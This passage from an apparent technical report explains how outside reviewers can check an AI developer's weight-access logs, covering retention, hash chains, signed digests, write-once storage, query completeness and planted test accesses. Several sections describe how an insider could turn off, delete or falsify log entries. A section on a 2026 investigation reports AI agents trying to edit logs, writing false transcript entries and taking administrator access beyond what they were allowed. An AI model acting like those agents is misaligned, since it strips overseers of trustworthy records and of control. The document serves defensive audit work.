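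A 12-month retention period is too short even for a 12-month claim with no sign of theft. The example developer's claim runs from October 1, 2025, to the end of September 2026. If the review starts on October 1, 2026, and takes three months, the entries for October to December 2025 will be deleted day by day during the review, and *k*, the share of records that still exist, will fall to 75%. The developer could avoid this by suspending deletion when the review starts, but it would have to remember to do so.

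Suppose instead that the review finds nothing, and two years later somebody offers the model for sale. The thief could have copied it at any time in the claim period, including the last day, so the reviewer has to search the whole period again. The oldest entries are then as old as the claim period plus the delay before discovery, and they have to survive until the search ends:

retention ≥ length of the claim + time from the end of the claim period to discovery + time to search.

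For a 12-month claim, a 26-month delay before discovery like Microsoft's and a three-month search, the developer would need to keep logs for 12 + 26 + 3 = 41 months. If it can reliably suspend deletion on the day of discovery, it doesn't need to allow for the search, and 38 months is enough. M-21-31's 30 months would be enough only if someone discovered the theft within 15 months of the end of the claim period, or within 18 months if the developer suspended deletion on the day of discovery.

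Entries need to be kept for longer than the time it takes to discover a theft. That period alone would preserve the entry for the theft itself, but to catch an insider who copies 40 files a week, as in the earlier example, the reviewer would need most of the year's entries to see that the same engineer kept appearing.

The 26 months is the weak part of this calculation because it comes from one case, in which the thief had to use a stolen key on Microsoft's own servers. Someone who runs stolen weights in private might never be discovered, so no retention period can be proved long enough. It may be better to keep the storage log for as long as the weights are secret and worth stealing, and then for another few years. Ten years of the example developer's reads would come to 1.6 terabytes and cost about $36 a month to store, or $3,600 if programs read each file in 100 pieces. The developer should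 keep other small records for the same period, such as permission changes, the history of logging settings and hourly totals of outgoing data.

For larger logs, 41 months is a reasonable starting point, and the developer can argue for a shorter period. Privacy rules may also be a reason to delete some records about staff sooner. If so, the developer can limit its claim to the period covered by the logs it still has.

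### Where the benchmarks fit badly

The two sets of rules were written for other systems, but they are useful as a minimum, and they give the reviewer terms such as "searchable" and "retrievable" that a developer can't easily interpret loosely.

The card standard requires logs of "individual user access". If the example developer copied that wording into its own policy, it could argue that model-loader isn't an individual user and leave out nearly all of its 104 million reads a year, along with the 2,000 made by a thief with a stolen model-loader credential. The wording of M-26-14 is safer because it requires agencies to be able to tell which items someone accessed and what identity they used. That identity could still be model-loader, so the developer would need the job and session records described earlier to trace the role to a person.

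Daily review has a similar problem. A person checking one entry per second, without sleeping, would need 23 days to get through a single round of loading. In practice, software does the review and a person sees only what it flags. A developer can truthfully say it reviews its weight-access logs every day even if the software would never flag the use of a valid credential to read the model from an unusual machine. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the rules the software applies.

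M-26-14's coverage targets are also too loose for weights. To reach Level 3, an agency must list at least 90% of a system's equipment and software in an inventory and have the required logs for at least 90% of what is listed. It can meet both targets with logs for only 81% of the system. At Level 1, the targets are 70% and 50%, so logs for 35% are enough. These may be sensible goals for an agency with tens of thousands of laptops, where one unlogged laptop matters little. But if the example developer had logs for 81% of its 24 stored copies, four or five complete copies of the model would have none.

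GAO's figures show that a written policy doesn't guarantee that logs are kept. Of 23 agencies, 20 missed a deadline set by the White House, and it took no break-in or lie to cause this. The comparison with developers is imperfect, because M-21-31 covered nearly every system in an agency and dozens of kinds of log, and two years was a short time to find the money. A developer with 24 copies of one model has a much smaller job. Still, if a developer's logs are missing, the most likely reason is that it never finished carrying out its own policy.

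A reviewer can test this quickly by asking for the oldest entry in each log. If the developer raised its retention period from 90 days to 41 months on October 1, 2026, the system had already deleted everything from before July 2026. Despite the excellent new policy, the archive won't hold a full 12-month claim period until the summer of 2027, or 41 months of entries until the end of 2029.

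## Who administers the logs and how tampering shows

A retention setting controls when the system deletes log entries automatically, but it doesn't stop an administrator from deleting them sooner. Even if the example developer promised to keep its storage log for 41 months, someone with the right permission could remove last night's entries this morning. The reviewer needs to find out who could do that and whether it would leave a trace.

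### Powers over a log

An administrator can undermine a log in four ways:

| Power | Effect on the log | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it off | No entries until someone turns it on again | Control-plane log, as a change of settings |
| Change what it records | Reads, or one account's reads, stop appearing while other entries continue | Control-plane log, as a change of settings |
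| Delete entries | Entries that the system wrote are missing | Any copy or hash of the log that the administrator can't reach |
| Write false entries | The log shows events that didn't happen, or names the wrong person | Another system's record of the same event |

Turning a log off or narrowing it reduces *r*, the share of accesses recorded. Deletion and false entries reduce *u*, the share of records that nobody has altered or removed.

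People can also hold these powers indirectly. Someone who manages permissions can grant themselves the right to delete logs, use it, and remove it an hour later. A list of job titles won't show this, so the reviewer should ask for an export of the permissions and of every change to them during the claim period. The export should include accounts that programs use, because an account like the 22 that models created inside OpenAI could have power over logs as well as machines.

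Suppose one administrator, Silva, runs both the storage that holds the weights and the log of who reads them. Silva copies the model and then deletes the log entries that show it. If the record of deletions is in the same place, Silva can delete that too. A reviewer would then see the same log whether or not Silva had copied the model, so the log is almost worthless as evidence about Silva.

A log that some people can edit can still be good evidence about L. Brandt, who can't edit it. If seven people could edit the log, the reviewer could limit the finding to everyone else and look for other evidence about those seven.

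### Who should hold the log

The developer can make Silva's plan harder by giving the log to someone else.

| Who holds the log | Who can no longer hide an access alone | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, separate account | A thief who breaks into only the weights account | An administrator with access to both accounts |
| Separate team | An administrator of the weights | Two people working together, or a manager with power over both teams |
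| Cloud provider | The developer's staff, for entries the provider writes and keeps | Some of the provider's staff |
| Outside holder with a copy | Staff of the developer or provider, for entries that have already arrived | Anyone who can stop or falsify entries before they leave |

The developer can easily keep the logs in a separate account. AWS's CloudTrail can deliver log files from several accounts to a single bucket, which the developer can put in an account that the weights administrators can't open. This protects the stored entries, but Silva may still be able to turn off logging from the weights account, so the developer has to move that permission as well. Anyone with a company-wide administrator role can undo both measures.

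Having a separate team administer the logs is better because Silva would then need an accomplice to tamper with them. Many companies let one team cover for another in an emergency, so the reviewer should ask how often that happened and for how long.

The cloud provider is further removed from the developer, but it records only what the developer has configured it to record, and it may deliver the logs to storage that the developer controls. Google and Microsoft both develop models and run clouds, so the provider isn't a separate party for their own models.

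The reviewer gets the most protection when an outside party holds the log, but the developer has good reasons to object, because a full log contains employees' names, machine addresses and a detailed picture of how the company works. The outside party can instead hold a short value calculated from the log. This value reveals practically nothing about the entries but exposes later changes to them.

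### From a hash to a chain

That value is a hash, the kind of cryptographic fingerprint described earlier. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any amount of data into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

Hashing each log entry separately would reveal an edit but not a deletion, because Silva could remove an entry and its hash together. A hash chain solves this by calculating each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

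hash *n* = H(hash *n* − 1, entry *n*).

The latest hash then depends on every entry so far and on their order. If Silva removes an entry from the middle, every later hash is wrong.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a version for computers that an attacker might take over:

1. The computer and a second, trusted computer start with the same secret key.
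2. For each new entry, the first computer extends the chain and uses the key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without the key.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one.

An attacker who takes over at noon finds only the noon key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't work out the 11:59 key or forge codes for earlier entries. The trusted computer still has the first key and can calculate all the later ones from it to check the log.

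Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker takes over the computer, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Their method also can't prevent anyone from deleting entries, and it reveals a deletion only once the trusted computer examines the log. Preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

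Someone can also cut off the end of a chain, and the remaining part will look valid. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the computer ends each log with a closing record and then erases the key, so an attacker who breaks in later can't shorten the log and write a new closing record. A weight-access log has no natural end while the model is in use, but the developer could close it every hour and start another.

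Schneier and Kelsey thought their method worthwhile only if the computer keeping the log couldn't send every entry to the trusted computer immediately. The example developer can easily send every entry immediately, since its 156 gigabytes of storage entries a year average about 5 kilobytes a second. The harder problem is that the developer probably runs both computers, so a reviewer may have no reason to trust either.

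### A tree of hashes

Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow because the reviewer needs every later entry, or at least a hash of each, to connect it to the latest hash. In a year's log of 104 million entries, that means 52 million hashes on average, or about 1.7 gigabytes.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* proposed arranging the hashes in a tree, so that the work grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The system hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

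transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records. Suppose the example developer's log has these four entries:

1. model-loader read part-0007 from gpu-412
2. model-loader read part-0008 from gpu-412
3. r.silva read part-0009 from a laptop
4. model-loader read part-0010 from gpu-412

Silva later changes entry 3 so that it names model-loader and gpu-412. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

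| Hash | Calculated from | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entry 1 | 5e21 | 5e21 |
| B | Entry 2 | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| C | Entry 3 | 1f4b | **d836** |
| D | Entry 4 | a2e9 | a2e9 |
| E | A and B | 63b0 | 63b0 |
| F | C and D | c915 | **08fa** |
| Root | E and F | 4ad2 | **b76e** |

A reviewer who saved the root 4ad2 before the change will see that the log no longer matches it. The root alone doesn't identify the altered entry, but a reviewer who saved the whole tree can find it by comparing the two versions from the top down. The differences lead to F, then to C, and so to entry 3.

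The developer can also prove that the original entry 3 was in the log without revealing the other three. It gives the reviewer entry 3 and the hashes D and E. The reviewer hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get F, combines E with F, and checks that the result is 4ad2.

That proof needed two hashes for four entries. Each time the log doubles, the tree gains a level and the proof gains a hash, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log2(*n*) hashes. A million entries require 20 hashes, and the developer's 104 million require 27, which take up 864 bytes instead of the chain's 1.7 gigabytes.

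Certificate Transparency uses this kind of tree on the public internet. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, but an impostor might trick a certificate company into issuing one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs of issued certificates, which website owners can search for any they didn't request.

Their design includes a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. If the log above grows from four entries to seven, the old root, 4ad2, becomes a branch of the new tree, and the new root combines it with a hash covering entries 5 to 7. A reviewer with the old root needs only that second hash to confirm that the first four entries have not changed. Most cases take more hashes. Going from three entries to seven, for example, takes four. The maximum is log2(*n*), rounded up, plus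 one, or 28 for the developer's log.

Logging speed is not much of an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's test system added more than 1,750 entries a second. At that rate, logging the 2 million reads in a round of loading would take about 19 minutes.

The short proofs are less useful for showing that the log contains no unauthorized reads, because twenty-seven hashes can show only that a particular entry is in it. The reviewer has to obtain all 104 million entries, recalculate the root, compare it with a saved copy, and then search the entries.

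### Why an outsider needs the hash from the time

The four-entry check works only because the reviewer already had the root 4ad2. If Silva controls the whole tree, Silva can change entry 3, recalculate C, F and the root, and present a log in which every hash is correct. Rehashing a full year of logs, 156 gigabytes, takes under three minutes at a gigabyte a second, a realistic speed for a modern processor.

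If reviewers first ask for the root in October, the developer can supply one that matches the log as it stands then, including any earlier changes. To detect those changes, reviewers need a root that someone outside the developer's control received and dated when it was produced.

Entries remain vulnerable to tampering until the next root leaves the company. Even hourly roots would leave Silva 33 minutes to remove the traces of a 27-minute copy. Sending a root every minute would leave much less time, and a year of roots would take up only about 17 megabytes. Schneier and Kelsey describe the same trade-off and suggest that a company adjust how often it sends log data as its view of the risk changes.

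The root should go to more than one recipient. A developer could keep two versions of a log and send the root of one to its auditor and the root of the other to a regulator. The auditor and the regulator can catch this by comparing the roots they received for the same minute. Laurie and colleagues warn that a certificate log could likewise show different versions to different users, and that their design doesn't prevent it.

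Inside the company, separate logs can protect each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that computers exchange their latest hashes and write the ones they receive into their own logs. If the storage log and the encryption-key log did this every hour, Silva couldn't rewrite the storage log without also rewriting the key log, which a different team might run.

Website owners have a reason to check certificate logs for unexpected entries, whereas nobody outside an AI developer would notice a read missing from a weight-access log. Laurie and colleagues also intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. The developer could copy this part of the design by having a key service refuse to decrypt the weights until it receives proof that the request is in the log. Someone could still copy weights that a job had already decrypted, but any new decryption through that service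 would leave an entry.

### CloudTrail's signed digests

CloudTrail has a built-in hash chain. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Every hour it also produces a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes. AWS signs each digest with a private key that customers don't have. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links the digests in a chain.

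Silva therefore can't rebuild the chain without AWS's private key. Silva may be able to delete both logs and digests, because CloudTrail puts them in the same bucket. But if Silva deletes a log file, the digest still lists it, and if Silva deletes a digest, the next one still refers to it.

CloudTrail sends a digest every hour, even when there is no activity, so the reviewer knows how many to expect. To support its 12-month claim, the developer needs 8,760 digests for each region where it keeps weights.

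Breaks in the chain need an explanation. In an example from AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, a customer turns validation off at noon on January 2 and back on at noon on January 10. CloudTrail creates no digests for log files delivered during those eight days, and the first digest afterward doesn't link to an earlier one. The log files may still exist, but someone could have edited them without creating a mismatch. If a customer stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the command that stopped it.

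Some breaks in the digest chain have innocent causes. A mistake in the bucket's permissions can prevent CloudTrail from delivering digests, and when it tries again they may arrive out of order, so the chain looks broken for a while. The reviewer can ask for CloudTrail's record of delivery errors before suspecting tampering.

AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that the feature is on by default for new trails created in the AWS console, and that a single option turns it off. The feature only produces digests, which someone still has to check. AWS's tool works on files in their original location, so a developer that has moved old logs to an archive needs another tool. The reviewer should run the check personally and get the public key from AWS, because a developer could sign a false set of digests with its own key.

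A log can pass validation and still be missing reads. If Silva leaves validation on but stops the trail from recording reads for an hour, as in the earlier example, all 8,760 digests still pass. If the trail records control-plane events, the log will also have entries for turning read recording off and back on, and Silva can't remove those without validation failing. But the reviewer will find them only by reading the log as well as validating it.

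### Write-once storage

Write-once storage is meant to prevent the deletions that hashes reveal. AWS's version, Object Lock, keeps a file from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, and a developer that says it uses "immutable storage" could mean either.

In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to remove the file early is to close the AWS account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the file, and the AWS console automatically sends the override they need. If Silva has that permission, Silva can delete files locked in governance mode.

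A developer following the retention calculation in the previous section could lock each log file in compliance mode for about 1,250 days, or 41 months. The reviewer should check the lock on individual files as well as the bucket's default, because a file's own setting can override the default. The developer should also keep the logs in an account that the weights administrators can't close.

AWS also offers a legal hold, which has no end date, and suggests it for customers expecting an external audit. A hold can suspend deletion when a review starts, but anyone with the relevant permission can remove it, so it protects less well against an insider than compliance mode does.

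A lock protects one version of a file, but people can still add newer versions. An ordinary delete command appears to succeed, but AWS only adds a marker that hides the locked version. Someone could also upload an altered log under the same name, and a reviewer who opened the latest version would read it instead of the original. The reviewer should therefore list every version of each log file and compare each version's hash with the one in the digest, which only the original will match.

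Object Lock requires the reviewer to trust AWS's software and staff. Crosby and Wallach make the same point about write-only devices, whose security depends on the device working correctly. A hash held by an outsider doesn't require that trust, but it can't restore a deleted entry, so the developer should use both.

### False entries and late copies

If a log matches a hash made when the entries were logged, the reviewer knows that nobody has changed them since. The entries could still have been false when the system wrote them. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes an email in which Kelsey gives this caveat about his and Schneier's method.

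The cloud provider writes the log entry for most reads of cloud storage, so the developer's staff can't easily make a false one. The risk of false entries is greater in records from the developer's own machines, such as those from host sensors and job schedulers. AWS also lets customers add events from outside its cloud to CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store of log entries. The reviewer should ask which entries came from the developer's systems, because a digital signature added later doesn't make them more accurate.

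Signed search results have a similar limit. AWS's *Validate CloudTrail Lake saved query results* explains how a customer can check that nobody has changed the results of a search since CloudTrail delivered them. But the signature would still be valid if the developer searched only one of its buckets.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted an outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigators had to deal with false entries and with a record that OpenAI collected late. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of OpenAI's agents realized they could edit or delete log files in their own containers, and some tried to. This didn't affect the investigation directly, because the investigators read separate transcripts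 that OpenAI's systems had recorded by a different mechanism.

Those transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, since about 7% contained some false entries that agents had produced. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but it couldn't rule them out. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

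The investigators also studied messages that the agents had left for each other on one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI copied these messages on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster running that server. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, because it had seen them try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and it thought they had little reason to try. But it had no transcripts from the days when agents took over the cluster, so it couldn't rule out changes.

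The investigation covered messages up to July 13. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the server's contents every night to a system that the agents couldn't reach, METR could have used the July 13 hashes to check whether anyone had changed those messages during the following week. A developer would have to send hashes routinely, because it can't know in advance which records an investigation will need. For each log of weight access, the reviewer should ask when a copy or hash first left its administrators' control, and whether anyone had gained unauthorized administrator rights before then.

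## Testing a log extract for completeness and accuracy

Often an engineer at the developer will query the log and give the reviewer a file of the results, called a log extract, rather than the whole log. Even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, the extract can be missing entries because the query left them out.

Financial auditors have the same problem. An auditor checking a company's unpaid bills works from a list the company produces. If the list omits 50 bills, the auditor can check every bill on it, find no mistakes, and approve accounts that understate what the company owes.

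### What auditors have to check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, gives auditors two ways to check a report that the company produced. They can test whether the report is accurate and complete, or they can test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness, such as limits on who can change the program that generates it. They must also decide whether the report is detailed enough. A weights reviewer could not learn who read the files from a list of daily totals, even if the totals were accurate.

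Under the same standard, auditors can't conclude that a control works just by asking the company's staff. They also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of it, so 12 monthly extracts from one faulty query are no better than a single extract.

Auditors often do too little of this work. PCAOB staff send audit firms comment forms about problems found during inspections. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that about 17% of the forms in both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of company data and reports. That is a share of the forms, not of all audits, but the auditors fell short even though they were professionals with a clear rule to follow.

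In June 2024 the PCAOB added a paragraph to its audit evidence standard about electronic information that a company receives from someone else and passes to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase orders. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did to it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over how the company handled it. The change applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) has since relaxed the requirement slightly, allowing auditors to skip the separate testing if they conclude that there is at most a remote possibility of a modification that would make the information unreliable.

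AS 1105 doesn't bind a weights reviewer, but both of its rules are useful for an extract from a cloud storage log. The cloud provider writes the entries, so they resemble information from outside the company. The developer's query then turns them into a company report. A reviewer should check the log files against the provider's signed digests, if there are any, and check the query separately.

### How SOC 2 examinations handle company reports

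In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers typically disclose the resulting reports on their websites' trust pages. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period. Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), for example, covers July 1, 2024, to June 30, 2025.

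Accounting firms perform these examinations under a different standard, AT-C 205, which also deals with company-produced information. The outline of O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* includes the topic "Evaluating the Reliability of the Entity's Information". The standard's wording may change, since the audit firm RSM discusses a proposed new version in a comment letter.

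Forvis Mazars' *IPE Fundamentals for SOC Examinations* (2026) explains that a report doesn't count as evidence just because a computer generated it or managers use it every day. Auditors check the systems it came from, the query's logic and parameters, and anything staff did by hand. If they can't rely on the report, they may have to do more testing, ask for other evidence, or conclude that the control didn't work. Keiter's *SOC 2 Challenges* gives the example of a list of terminations that should cover a calendar year but stops on October 31. An auditor who has only a spreadsheet can't see the instructions that produced it, so Keiter suggests keeping screenshots of the query's parameters.

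A cloud provider's SOC 2 report is of limited help to a weights reviewer. PCAOB staff advise auditors to ask whether such a report covers the controls that matter, what it excludes, and how long ago the period it covers ended. Customers are supposed to operate some controls themselves, including read logging in cloud storage, and PCAOB staff found that some auditors relied on such a report without testing the customer-operated controls.

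### The direction of testing

Suppose the reviewer picks 60 entries from the extract and finds that all 60 match the original log files and the job scheduler's records. That is good evidence that the entries are accurate. But the result would be the same if the query had left out a theft, because the reviewer can't pick an entry that isn't in the extract. To test completeness, the reviewer has to start with an access known from another source and look for it in the extract.

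AS 1105 makes the same distinction for financial accounts. "Existence or occurrence" means that recorded transactions happened, and "completeness" means that the accounts include every transaction they should. Varsity Tutors' *CPA Quiz*, an exam-preparation page, explains how to test for completeness. To find bills missing from the year-end accounts, an auditor checks whether payments made after year-end were for debts the company already owed by then. Comparing the total on the company's list of bills with the total in its ledger doesn't test completeness, because the same bill could be missing from both.

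In weight-access logs, missing entries are the main danger. A developer has little reason to invent accesses, though an insider might change the name recorded for one.

An easy first check is to compare the extract with the job scheduler's records. The scheduler shows that M. Okafor's job 7731 began loading the model on gpu-412 at 09:15:40, so the extract should contain 2,000 reads from that machine soon afterward. The reviewer can repeat this for other jobs. A thief probably won't have started a job, however, so the check mainly shows whether the extract includes ordinary loading. Planted accesses (harmless reads made to see whether they appear) and records from independent systems can test whether it includes other kinds of access.

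### Checking the query

The reviewer should first find out which system the query searched. Many companies copy their logs into a search tool, which may have lost entries during copying or may delete them sooner than the original storage does. In many databases, the table that a query names is actually another saved query, which could leave out the model-loader account even if the first query has no filters. The reviewer should ask for the definition of each saved query, tracing them back to the original log files.

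The next item is the exact text of the query, including any values the engineer typed in. Each filter needs a reason. A filter that keeps only successful reads, for example, would remove evidence of failed attempts to get in. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should confirm that logs cover failures as well as successes.

A query can omit records even when its dates look right. If it ends at "2026-09-30" with no time, many databases will stop at midnight at the start of that day and omit the last 24 hours of the claim period. If the claim period is in UTC but the database uses California time, a query starting on October 1, 2025, will omit the first seven hours, because midnight in California was 07:00 UTC. Seven hours is enough time for a thief to copy the model 15 times, at 27 minutes per copy.

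The reviewer should then watch an engineer rerun the query and compare the number of results with the number of entries in the extract. This can reveal that someone edited the file or that a program cut it short. For example, an Excel worksheet holds just over a million rows, about half the entries from one round of loading.

Suppose the example developer produces its extract with this query:

```
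SELECT * FROM storage_log
WHERE location IN (the 23 copies in our accounts)
  AND operation = 'read'
  AND time >= '2025-10-01 00:00 UTC'
  AND time <  '2026-10-01 00:00 UTC'
```

The dates are right. The query omits the 24th copy because the cloud partner holds that log. The extract contains 104,104,000 entries, as the reviewer would expect from 52 weekly restarts if one read in a thousand needs repeating.

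The error is in the third line. In this storage system, copying a file directly to another location produces a "copy" entry, not a "read" entry. The developer's claim covers copying, but the engineer who wrote the query was thinking of downloads. The log contains 8,000 copy entries, enough for four copies of the model. Three of those copies match approved requests for the replica, the backup and the partner's copy. Someone made the fourth without approval one night in March.

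| Test | What the reviewer finds | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the query and compare the counts | 104,104,000 both times | No |
| Trace 60 entries from the extract to the original log files | All 60 match | No |
| Compare the filters with the claim | The claim covers copying, but the query selects only reads | Yes |
| Remove the operation filter and count entries by type | 8,000 copy entries are not in the extract | Yes |
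| Start with the approved request for the backup and look for it in the extract | No entries for it | Yes |

A developer would probably find the two tests that miss the error easiest to offer. Rerunning a faulty query reproduces the fault. Removing the filter takes a few minutes and finds the unapproved copy directly, but only because the storage system logged copying. If it hadn't, the count would have contained no copy entries and nothing would have looked wrong. The approved request for the backup would still have exposed the gap, because the reviewer would know that someone had copied 2,000 files and would find no record of it.

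### Okta's missed downloads

Okta, which provides sign-in services to businesses, made a similar mistake while investigating a real intrusion. Between September 28 and October 17, 2023, an intruder used a stolen credential for a service account to access files that customers had uploaded to Okta's support system. Some files contained sign-in tokens, which the intruder used to hijack users' sessions at five customers.

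The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, and Okta began investigating the same day. For 14 days its investigators missed the intruder's downloads, although the log contained them. According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), opening a file from within a support case logged one type of event, while going straight to the Files tab, as the intruder did, logged a different type with a different record number. The investigators had looked at access to support cases and then at the log entries linked to those cases, so they missed the entries from the Files tab.

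On October 13, another customer, BeyondTrust, gave Okta a network address associated with the intruder. Okta searched for that address and by October 16 had found the service account and events it hadn't seen before. Auditors would call this a completeness test because it started with a fact from outside the log.

On October 18 Okta noticed that its log data also lacked the last few hours of the intruder's access because some entries had arrived late. It ran the query again, found more downloaded files, and identified Cloudflare as the fifth customer whose sessions the intruder had targeted. A reviewer of weight-access logs who receives an extract the day after the claim period ends should have the developer rerun the query a week or so later to catch late entries.

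In *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Bradbury (2023) told customers on October 20 that Okta had notified everyone affected, and that for anyone it had not contacted, "there is no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". At that point Okta believed the intruder had accessed files from 134 customers, less than 1% of the total.

In November Okta found that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing the users of its support system. Okta had recreated this report during its first investigation but left on the standard filters, which the intruder had removed. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, the investigators noticed that the intruder's file was larger than their own. When they removed the filters, the sizes nearly matched. The report contained the names and email addresses of all the system's users, so the intrusion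 affected nearly all customers of Okta's two main products, except some in separate government environments. For almost all users, the report held no other contact information, so the harm was much smaller than that from a stolen session. But Okta had wrongly told customers in October that it had already notified everyone affected.

Okta's investigators had every reason to find the downloads, but they missed them without anyone hiding them. A weights reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every way to open, copy or export a file in each storage system, and the event type each one produces. Weight-access logs also often record how many bytes the system sent, which a reviewer can use in the same way as the file size that exposed the filter error.

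### When one missing copy is the whole loss

Financial auditors look for material errors, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. SOC 2 has a similar threshold, since a company's controls need only "materially" meet the criteria, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. Investors won't care if $2,000 is missing from a company's $104 million list of bills. The theft of one copy of the weights accounts for 2,000 of the 104 million reads in the example developer's log, which is the same share, but it is what the reviewer is looking for.

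A small random sample will probably catch a common error but miss a single theft. If 5% of entries were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 2,000 of the log's 104 million entries were reads by a thief, the same sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and the reviewer would need to sample about 156,000 entries to reach 95%. AS 1105 allows auditors to test every item if they can automate the test or if the risk is significant. Both conditions apply here, so the reviewer should have software check every entry, although this won't find reads that the query omitted.

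Auditors can also usually assume more honesty than a weights reviewer safely can. They look for fraud, and PCAOB staff give that as one reason to test whether a list is complete. But under AS 1105, auditors aren't expected to be experts in spotting forged documents, and they must do extra work on authenticity only if something suggests a problem. A weights reviewer has to consider that the person who wrote the query may also have copied the model. Watching that person run the query is of limited use, because observation is evidence only about the moment when it takes place, and people may work differently while someone is watching (AS 1105).

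An auditor could reply that this is why the standard allows tests of the controls behind a report. The example developer could save the query in a repository where any change needs a second person's approval. It could also have software check daily that the original log files and the search tool contain the same number of entries, and send an alert if they don't. Unlike the reviewer, these controls operate all year. To leave out one night in March, someone would need an accomplice or a way around the daily comparison.

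This answer probably narrows the gap a lot, provided the reviewer tests the controls more strictly than an auditor might. If the comparison failed on a single day of the year, a reviewer who checked 25 of the 365 days would have a 93% chance of missing it. A computer can check all 365 with little extra work. AS 1105 lets auditors choose between testing the report and testing the controls, but a weights reviewer should do both, because removing a filter and counting again takes almost no effort.

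The controls need checking too. PCAOB staff found that some auditors tested a control but not the data it depended on. If a collection program discarded copy entries before they reached the original log files or the search tool, the daily counts would match on all 365 days, even though both sources would lack entries for the 2,000 copies made in March.

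## Planted accesses and independent records

To find entries that a program discarded before anyone counted them, the reviewer can plant a harmless access and look for it in the log, or compare the log with a record from separate equipment.

### How to plant an access

The reviewer should choose routes for planted accesses from the earlier table. A developer probably logs downloads from main storage best, and testing that route gives no information about the other nine.

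| Route | Harmless test | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage, replica or checkpoint | Download a marker file from the folder that holds the weights | A read entry in that location's storage log |
| Copying between storage locations | Copy the marker file to another account | A copy entry that names the destination |
| Backup | Restore the marker file somewhere else | An entry for the restore, and entries for later reads of the restored file |
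| A machine's disk or memory | Load a small test model, open a session and dump the memory | A session recording, a dump file and entries from the host sensor |
| Data center | Carry out a blank drive | Door, camera and equipment-disposal records that show it leaving |

A marker file contains random numbers instead of weights, so a tester can send it outside the company without leaking any weights. It should have the same size, permissions and naming style as the real files and be in the same folder. If it is in a separate folder, the logging settings might cover that folder but not the one with the weights.

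Some logging rules and alerts may apply only to particular files, and a marker file won't test those. The reviewer can test them with a supervised read, in which an engineer reads one real weight file (0.05% of the example developer's model) on a machine inside the developer's network while the reviewer watches. The engineer then deletes the copy.

The tests should also use different credentials. One good test is to read the weights from a laptop with the model-loader credential, because this imitates a theft that looks much like ordinary loading.

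The reviewer should choose the test times at random, including nights and weekends, and keep them secret from the people who run the log. If Silva, the administrator in the earlier example, knew the schedule, Silva could turn logging on before each test and off afterward. But somebody at the developer, such as the general counsel, has to approve the tests in writing, or the tester will be making the kind of unauthorized access that the developer says never happened. The reviewer can give the counsel a hash of the schedule before the tests begin and the schedule itself when they end, so that nobody can pass off a real theft as a test by adding it to the schedule later.

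For each test, the reviewer checks whether a log entry appeared, how long it took to appear, and whether it has the right account, file and result. The reviewer also checks whether an alert fired, who received it and what they decided. An incident at OpenAI shows why the decision matters. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted the company that something in its research environment was probing other machines for open network services. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents had gained administrator access to the company's internal package server the day before, and they used it until July 4.

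The planted entries should stay in the log until the review ends. If the reviewer finds them in the extract, the log recorded and kept them, and the developer's query returned them. The faulty query in the previous section selected only reads, so a planted copy operation would have exposed it.

### What a run of successful tests proves

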